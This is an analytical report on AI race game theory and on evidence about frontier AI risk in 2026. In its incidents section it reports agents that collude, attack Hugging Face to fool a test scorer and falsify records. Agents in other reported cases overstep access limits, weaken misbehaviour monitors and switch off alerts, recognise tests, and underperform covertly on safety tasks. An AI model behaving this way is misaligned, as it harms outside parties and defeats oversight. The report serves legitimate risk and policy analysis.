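Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Here *e* measures *enmity* and plays the same role as *a* in the expected-loss formula. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

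The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, because the prize only matters if the AI works. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and now has an extra risk ε of causing a disaster when it does. Gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

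s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams mean less safety, and so does more enmity. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, so it makes everyone safer.

The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
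| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, a race in which capabilities are public is more dangerous, averaged over all possible leads, than one in which no team knows where it stands. When capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so it cuts more corners when its rival is close. But if skill counts for little and enmity is low, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. When teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then likely to be capable enough not to need shortcuts.

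The expression Δ/*e*, the lead divided by enmity, formally supports the claim by Aschenbrenner and Anthropic that a larger lead lets the leader be careful. But it also weakens that claim as an argument against a slowdown, for two reasons. First, halving enmity would make the leader as safe as doubling its lead. Second, Δ is the distance to the nearest competitor of any nationality. Chinese models trail by months, so a leading American company's closest rival is usually another American company. A bigger lead over China would not relieve the pressure from that rival, but common standards among American companies might.

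Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result about the number of firms through a different mechanism. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. They suggest that mergers, regulation of resources or ways for firms to commit in advance can help in some circumstances.

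### When pacing pays

In the models so far, players make one choice they can't change, or choose between two fixed speeds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. They wrote the paper after Amodei's September essay, to find out when profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without a government forcing them to.

Each firm picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The safety threshold is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment. The *hazard*, the probability of disaster per unit of time, grows with the distance above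 the threshold. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger at once, because existing models stay risky until the threshold rises to their level.

A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB)

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits rise at rate α with its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's. They assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

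Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly on the threshold, and let δ be the rate at which they discount future profits. If both pace, they advance at speed *g* and run no risk. Profits grow at rate *g*(α − β), and the value of the whole stream, per unit of current profit, is

pacing = 1/(δ − g(α − β))

If both race, they advance at speed 1 and profits grow faster, at rate α − β. But they may lose everything. A constant hazard λ reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would:

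racing = 1/(δ − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger. The discount rate then cancels, and what remains is

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

In the full model, the hazard rises as the firms move away from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh therefore apply the condition to an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

The right-hand side is the growth both firms give up by pacing. With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If time runs in years, a hazard of 0.10 means about a 9.5% chance of disaster each year. With *g* = 0.9, the required hazard falls to 0.02, because pacing hardly slows firms down when safety research is fast.

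### Would either firm keep to it?

The calculation above shows what the firms would prefer if they could decide together. But whether each firm would keep pacing when it could break away depends on α and β separately, so let α = 0.5 and β = 0.3.

At an effective hazard below 0.10, firms do not keep pacing. A firm that races alone from the threshold does at least as well as it would if both raced, because a slower rival takes less of its profit. So if joint racing beats joint pacing, either firm gains by racing whatever the other does. The lower cutoff for an equilibrium is therefore the same as the cutoff from comparing joint racing with joint pacing, (1 − *g*)(α − β).

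The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, or 0.25 here. If a firm slows down while its rival never does, it gives up growth at the full rate α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. It will therefore slow down only if the hazard is above 0.25. Above that cutoff, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

Between 0.10 and 0.25 both patterns are equilibria, and the firms are back in a stag hunt. Both would prefer that they both pace, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down, gets no response and then resumes racing. It earns 0.3396 for every unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a firm that expects no response will still not slow down first.

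In the pacing equilibrium, when one firm is ahead and both are near the threshold, the leader may hold back while the follower races to catch up, and they advance together only after it has done so. Amodei wants American companies to slow down without letting China draw level, which this equilibrium does not support. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and would be dangerous anyway. Firms that delay restraint may therefore lose their incentive to slow down.

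### Hidden progress and mistrust

AI companies use their best models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag L. A firm that breaks an agreement can develop at full speed for that long before its rival notices, gaining a lead of (1 − *g*)L that the rival cannot erase.

In the middle range of hazards, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the discount rate of 0.3 and constant hazard of 0.15 used above, the longest tolerable lag is about 1.8 years. At a hazard of 0.12, it is about eight months. Pacing fails below the lower cutoff however short the lag is, and at or above the upper cutoff it survives a lag of any length. Placing outside evaluators in each company, the first step in Amodei's plan, would help by shortening the lag. The game-theory model probably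 understates the need for these evaluators, since a company could lose control of an AI system it has never released.

The earlier *Racing to Ruin* models firms that can stop only once, permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they stop at a definite point, though never sooner than a monopolist would. If detection is slow, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also find that at middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait until the other has stopped, and only much faster detection restores an early stop.

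These results are consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, because they concern a different kind of information. The teams in Armstrong's model learn how close a rival is and can react only by cutting safety. A firm that learns whether its rival has slowed down can slow down in return. An agreement to pace frontier AI therefore needs to monitor what firms do, and a public ranking of models is a poor substitute.

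### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results about firms might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though several things would change.

A firm in the model loses only its profits in a disaster. A government that cares whether its citizens survive has more to lose, which should make restraint easier. But states may also care more than firms about relative position, which would put β close to α. With α at 0.5, raising β from 0.3 to 0.45 lowers the first cutoff from 0.10 to 0.025 and leaves the second at 0.25. Two bitter rivals gain very little by racing together, so even a small hazard makes joint pacing better for both, though each still loses heavily by slowing alone. Rivalry therefore widens the range of hazards in which the outcome depends on trust, but it does not make a race inevitable, at least until β exceeds α and the model no longer applies.

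States are also better than companies at hiding their work. A company can invite evaluators in, and a court can enforce a contract between two companies in the same country, but a military programme may stay secret for years, which corresponds to a very long lag. Politicians who face an election soon may be less patient than the firms in the model, and impatience favours racing when the worst dangers come late in the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the two countries directly and finds that existential risk which accumulates over time could create conditions for cooperation.

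### When a moratorium serves each side

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also has states as its players, and unlike most of the other models it gives one of them a head start. Each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins loses control of its superintelligence 15% of the time, and a state that pauses takes full precautions. Roussel, Lauwaert and their co-authors base the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Four other variables describe the situation:

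- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (it does not matter who wins) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be far above 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is high when nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible or what it would take.

In this model, a "moratorium" is a delay for safety reasons. One of the two states still builds superintelligence eventually, so the model does not cover a permanent ban.

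Each state has two thresholds for C. It pauses above the lower one if its rival also pauses, and above the higher one even if its rival races. The paper's formulas give these values when W = 1 and σ = 0.1. With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice.

| Gap | State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
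| 0.2 | Leader | Always | C above 1.4 |
| 0.2 | Laggard | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

At parity, both states race if C is below 1.6, because racing against a pausing rival raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier, lowering the 1.6 threshold to about 0.8 when W = 0.7. Greater uncertainty about whether a sprint will succeed also makes restraint easier, because it makes sprinting less tempting.

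With a gap of 0.2, the leader has little to gain by racing against a rival that has paused. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%, but its own AI will be safe if it wins. The laggard, however, will probably lose unless it takes risks. So for any C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, a case the paper calls "Subversion". American opponents of a slowdown fear something close to this, but here the leader is still right to pause by its own values. When C is above 3.6, the only stable outcome is for both to pause.

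A threshold of 3.6 for C is low for anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone. But the thresholds depend on a strong assumption about speed. In the model, a racer gains speed in proportion to the safety it sacrifices. If a small sacrifice could bring a large gain in speed, the laggard would hold back only at a much higher C. It is also unclear how many months a gap of 0.2 represents. And C is whatever a government believes it to be. Roussel and his co-authors argue that the perceived cost is rising, but their evidence consists mainly of open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes from 2023 to 2025. None of this shows how much weight the leaders of the United States or China would give the danger when making a decision.

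### The closing window

None of these models lets a player attack, though a state might do so if it expected to lose permanently. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that pursuing a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes". They recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not go through with it, and China developed nuclear weapons.

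Suppose a government values its present position at 1, permanent subjugation at 0 and the aftermath of a war at 0.2. It does better to attack if it thinks the chance of subjugation is otherwise above 80%. The leader can promise not to abuse its power, but the promise is hard to believe because nobody could enforce it afterwards. Rendall and colleagues mention the idea that AGI might one day help states make binding commitments, but that would come too late if the danger of war is greatest just before AGI arrives.

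Nuclear weapons change both sides of this calculation. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will probably not let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb, while the attacker cannot rehearse the operation. If he is right, a nuclear-armed laggard has less reason to fear subjugation. It also has more to lose by attacking, because the leader would have nuclear weapons too. If the value of war fell from 0.2 to 0.02, attacking would make sense only to a government that was 98% sure it would otherwise be subjugated.

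Karl Mueller replies in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a state might attack because it fears that its rival will soon be capable of a disarming strike, even if such a strike is a fantasy. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* accordingly treats China's expectations as a premise that needs its own defence, since Beijing might not expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, built a framework of the variables that make a preventive attack more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI concluded from their research that teaching officials how powerful AI may become could help them prepare for it, but could also make them more willing to strike.

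Armstrong and colleagues' model and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* both show benefits from a large lead, but neither includes the fear that such a lead would cause in a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the leader try to reduce this fear by showing credibly that it would not use its advantage to trample other states. Partial reassurance may be enough, since lowering the rival's estimate from 85% to 75% would prevent the attack in the example above.

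Slowing down doesn't always make a race safer. Sarah Kreps, whose chapter opens the debate in Kreps and colleagues, thinks the dangerous time is the period before AGI when each side has to guess what the other has, and that a faster, more transparent race would shorten it. Miles Brundage argues in response that speed itself leads countries to cut corners. Kreps's case also depends heavily on transparency, and countries in a race have good reasons to keep secrets. A mutual slowdown with monitoring would reduce the ambiguity more reliably, but one without monitoring might prolong it.

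### What the models cannot show

Most of these models assume that both sides agree on how dangerous AI is. Suppose instead that one government puts the chance of disaster at 20% and the other at 2%. The second government faces the prisoner's dilemma in the first table, so it builds whatever the first does. The first knows this, and its best reply in the second table is to build too, which gives it −1.8 instead of −2.6. So one government that thinks the risk is low is enough to start a race, and the more worried one then joins. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires shared knowledge of the risks as well as ways to check compliance.

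States are also not single players. American companies compete with each other, presidents face elections, and a policy that serves a party for four years may not serve the country for twenty. China's companies and officials have their own conflicting interests. In most of the models, whoever builds AGI first wins a prize, but the country that comes second might copy the technology cheaply and use it better. Racing might even slow a country down if it caused an accident that turned the public against AI.

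When a game has two equilibria, the mathematics cannot predict which one will occur, because that depends on history, diplomacy and what each side thinks the other is thinking. The results of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* depend almost entirely on the hazard and on *g*, the speed of safety progress, and nobody has measured either. Fudenberg and Koh also hold *g* fixed, but a slowdown could raise or lower it, depending on whether safety research gains more from extra time than it loses from weaker models.

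## Evidence on the danger, and on what extra time would buy

Nobody can measure the danger of frontier AI directly, so people estimate it from incidents, safety tests and researchers' judgement. The incidents became much more serious in 2026. Most involve *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own using other software.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have, to find out what the models could do.

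*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from more than a thousand transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found a way to message each other. Many of these had impossible tasks. Within hours they could produce the right code for any task by cheating, but they reasoned that the automated scorer might detect this and fail them. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

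The attack was pointless because OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its code. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's products and customer data were unaffected.

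The damage was modest for an attack of this size, but the agents' conduct is more worrying. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Only a small share of the agents found the message board, but of the 533 active on it while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% quickly took part. A low average rate of misbehaviour is therefore not very reassuring if agents can recruit each other. At least a fifth also showed interest in falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer and were not thinking about people.

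OpenAI was slow to notice. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a similar message board. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that sighting was, and testing resumed within days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

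People disagree about how close this came to a loss of control. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He says that, unlike in a takeover attempt, the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over. Christiano is a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

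A sceptic can reply that these two things matter most. The agents were trying to get a good test score, often got in each other's way and gained nothing. Still, the case counts against Andreessen's argument that AI is harmless because it has no goals of its own, since the goal of passing a test was enough to lead the agents to attack another company.

### Other incidents, and how many there may be

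In September OpenAI began publishing cases of model misalignment under a voluntary scheme, starting with six in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that there were 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had refused it access. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". Both had questioned whether they were allowed to act. In the most recent case, a model assigned to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

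A few days later OpenAI disclosed that agents working on routine coding tasks had weakened its system for flagging misbehaviour and switched off some of its alerts. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation. This looks like a change for the worse, because METR's catalogue of earlier cases, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 25 in which an agent both overstepped its task and acted deceptively, but none in which it effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence.

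Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models also broke into the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Their behaviour is therefore easier to excuse than that of the OpenAI agents, which knew they were attacking a real company.

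Such cases are hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic found three of its incidents among about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests where it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents in all, and nothing else as severe. That is about one incident per 47,000 transcripts in the first search and one per 120 million in the second. The second rate is so low partly because the model had little opportunity to break into anything in many of those transcripts.

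The total number of incidents is just as uncertain. California counts 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but the state is suing OpenAI and so has reason to count generously. Companies have reason to count narrowly when they decide what to publish, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like the Hugging Face attack. A rising count could mean that agents are behaving worse or that companies are looking harder for incidents.

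### Safety tests

Tests avoid some of these problems because a developer can put a model in the same situation many times. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, used such tests as part of its argument that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Claude models was low. It argued first that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, then discussed how Anthropic trains them, what its alignment tests found and how it monitors their work.

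METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal the risk if it were higher. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

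This kind of reassurance does not last, because capabilities are growing quickly. METR attributes most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement to AI itself, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, developers need better safeguards before the models become strong, and slower progress would give developers more time to build those safeguards.

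One recent result looks much more encouraging. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment, and checked whether they used passwords or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). The rate fell either because Anthropic had largely corrected the behaviour or because the newer model was better at recognising a test.

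There is some reason to suspect the second. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that in 96% of cases an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. This does not mean that the model believed it was being tested or behaved differently because of it. But only the other 4% of cases show how the model acts when the idea has not occurred to it, and those cases most resemble ordinary use.

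A model that suspects it is being tested may sometimes behave worse than it would in real use. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how they are being assessed heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. Tests could therefore overstate the danger in some situations and understate it in others.

Developers also read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This helped OpenAI and the outside investigators understand the Hugging Face attack. But Fortune reported that in OpenAI's tests of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. AISI also found that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

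### What researchers expect

AI researchers disagree widely about the danger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to about 16%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

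The median was higher, at 10%, when Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so these numbers are not careful calculations. Most of the people invited did not reply, and the survey dates from October 2023, before the incidents of 2026.

Skilled forecasters have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events, was 0.38%. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. But the organisers later found that both groups had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. The superforecasters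 had underestimated it by more, which weakens the case for trusting them on AI.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They may be less worried because they know less, or people who worry about AI may be more likely to read about it.

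People inside the companies are divided too. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem* reports that Axios spoke to more than 20 sources. Some thought the technical problems could eventually be solved, while others wanted their employers to permanently stop training smarter models. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover near 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he hopes they will do better.

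*AI as Normal Technology* makes the most developed case that such fears are overstated. It argues that companies will not trust an AI system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones, so a system with dangerous faults would fail long before it could do great harm. It also argues that better security and monitoring would deal with most of the remaining risk, as they do for other technologies. The 2026 incidents give this view some support, since nearly all those described above happened during testing or internal work, and OpenAI and Anthropic could fix many of the weaknesses involved.

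But a trial period works only if a system behaves the same way afterwards, and a model that recognises tests may not. Systems can also take access before anyone trusts them with it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

### What extra time would buy

Some faults are easy to fix once people look for them. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, after finding unwanted behaviour. HotNews.ro reported that a later review found problems, including opportunities to cheat, in more than 10% of the model's active training environments. Those opportunities matter because developers train models by rewarding success, so a model that cheats undetected learns to cheat. OpenAI found that this had happened during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

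People can check training environments and repair monitoring systems in weeks or months. A company in a hurry is tempted to skip this work, so a modest slowdown would probably help, but only if someone is required to use the extra time for safety. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting of a message board in May and the attack in July, and did not use them well.

It is less clear how much an extra year would help with the harder problem of training a model to behave well in situations its developers did not foresee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) found that some alignment training carries over to very different situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. It also helped to train them on stories about AI systems behaving well and on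 documents explaining how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not behaviour in separate audits.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was more pessimistic in December, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was describing what usually happens, which is compatible with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that some methods work better than others. Their experiments also show why a good test score can be misleading, since the training that most resembled the test was the least useful. Finding this out takes time, because researchers have to train several versions of a model and then examine each in ways its training did not prepare it for.

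AI could speed up this research, but perhaps not as much as it speeds up everything else. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria on the safety versions and about 16% on the others. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. The cause may be fairly innocent. Mowshowitz quotes Marcus Williams, who suggests that the model treats such tasks as suspicious and underperforms instead of refusing openly. Whatever the cause, the gap would make safety research fall further behind when both kinds of work depend on AI.

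Human checking could also fall behind. In August, Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a letter from AISI to the British prime minister. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can review, companies will have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. AISI says it does not know when or how much progress will speed up, and that a shortage of chips or data could slow it. But if the acceleration continues, each month of delay would give people more time to check the work before it is used in a new model.

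This supports Amodei's view that time is more useful now than it was in 2023. But a pause that also stopped safety work on the newest models would lose much of the benefit.

### From evidence to a probability

None of this yields a firm probability, because people can accept the same facts and still disagree about what they imply. Suppose the incidents of 2026 were twice as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. Someone who started at a 10% chance of catastrophe should then raise it to about 18%, and someone who started at 2% should raise it to about 4%.

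In the expected-loss example, where slowing cuts the danger by 40%, the first person would now favour slowing if the badness of a rival-led world was below about 0.76, up from 0.38. The second person's limit would rise only from 0.07 to 0.14. The factor of two is also a guess. If capable agents were bound to cause incidents like these whether or not a catastrophe was coming, the factor would be close to one and neither person should change their mind.

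More openness would help, but only up to a point. METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic, which then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. So even people with full access to the evidence may not agree on how much AI is accelerating research.

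The benefit of extra time is equally hard to estimate. With the corrected death rate, waiting is worthwhile in Bostrom's model if safety work cuts a 10% chance of catastrophe by about 6% a year. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, misbehaviour in Anthropic's sandbox test fell by 92% in about five months. If the real danger fell even a tenth as much, waiting would easily be worthwhile by that standard. But if the newer model mainly learned to recognise the test, the gain might be close to zero. Anthropic also made this improvement while developing new models quickly, so the result doesn't show how much more it would have achieved by going slower.

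## How large the US lead is

Under Amodei's plan, how much democracies could slow down depends on how large their lead is and what they lead in. Bauschard lists a dozen possible areas, including cyber defence, robotics, energy and technical education.

### A lead in what?

The United States has the most capable models and the most money behind them. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's latest AI Index counted 50 notable American models to China's 30 and put private American investment at $285.9 billion. China led in research publications and robots.

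China also manufactures far more, which matters if AI is to change the military balance. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that China's manufacturing and defence industries were more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, mainly asked for tighter chip controls, but he also warned that the United States could win at the frontier and still lose its strategic advantage if its companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies were slow to use AI.

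Which country leads in everyday use depends on the measure. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, seven of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 were Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. JPMorganChase describes the US as betting on frontier capability and China as betting on adoption and on building AI into physical systems.

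Anthropic divides the contest into four parts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability while AI changes the economy. It considers intelligence the most important because better models also help with adoption and distribution. But it accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and more widely.

Proposals for a slowdown mostly concern the development of new models, however, so the gap in model capability bears on them most directly.

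### The gap in months

Researchers usually measure the US lead by counting the months between an American model first reaching a certain score and a Chinese model matching it. The blogger scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model. It would be more useful to a government, but it is a forecast that depends on guesses about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

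The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The lead varies so much partly because companies release models at irregular intervals. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 came out in December 2024 and scored about 143 on the index, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 144 the following March. Alibaba's Qwen3 passed both in July 2025, with about 145. That was seven months after o1 but only four after Gemini 2.5 Pro, although less than two points separated the two American models. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Qwen3 runs from about 142 to 148, and since the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, that range covers more than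 five months of progress.

Many of the best Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks such models, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Neither model had changed, but the gap grows by a day every day until the country behind releases something better.

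Several measurements suggest that China narrowed the gap in the first half of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In its technical paper, DeepSeek placed its own V4 model three to six months behind, as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports.

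Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The average difference in score was 8 points. At the older pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would have taken about seven months, so the frontier seems to have been moving faster. When progress speeds up, the gap in time can shrink even if the gap in capability stays the same or grows.

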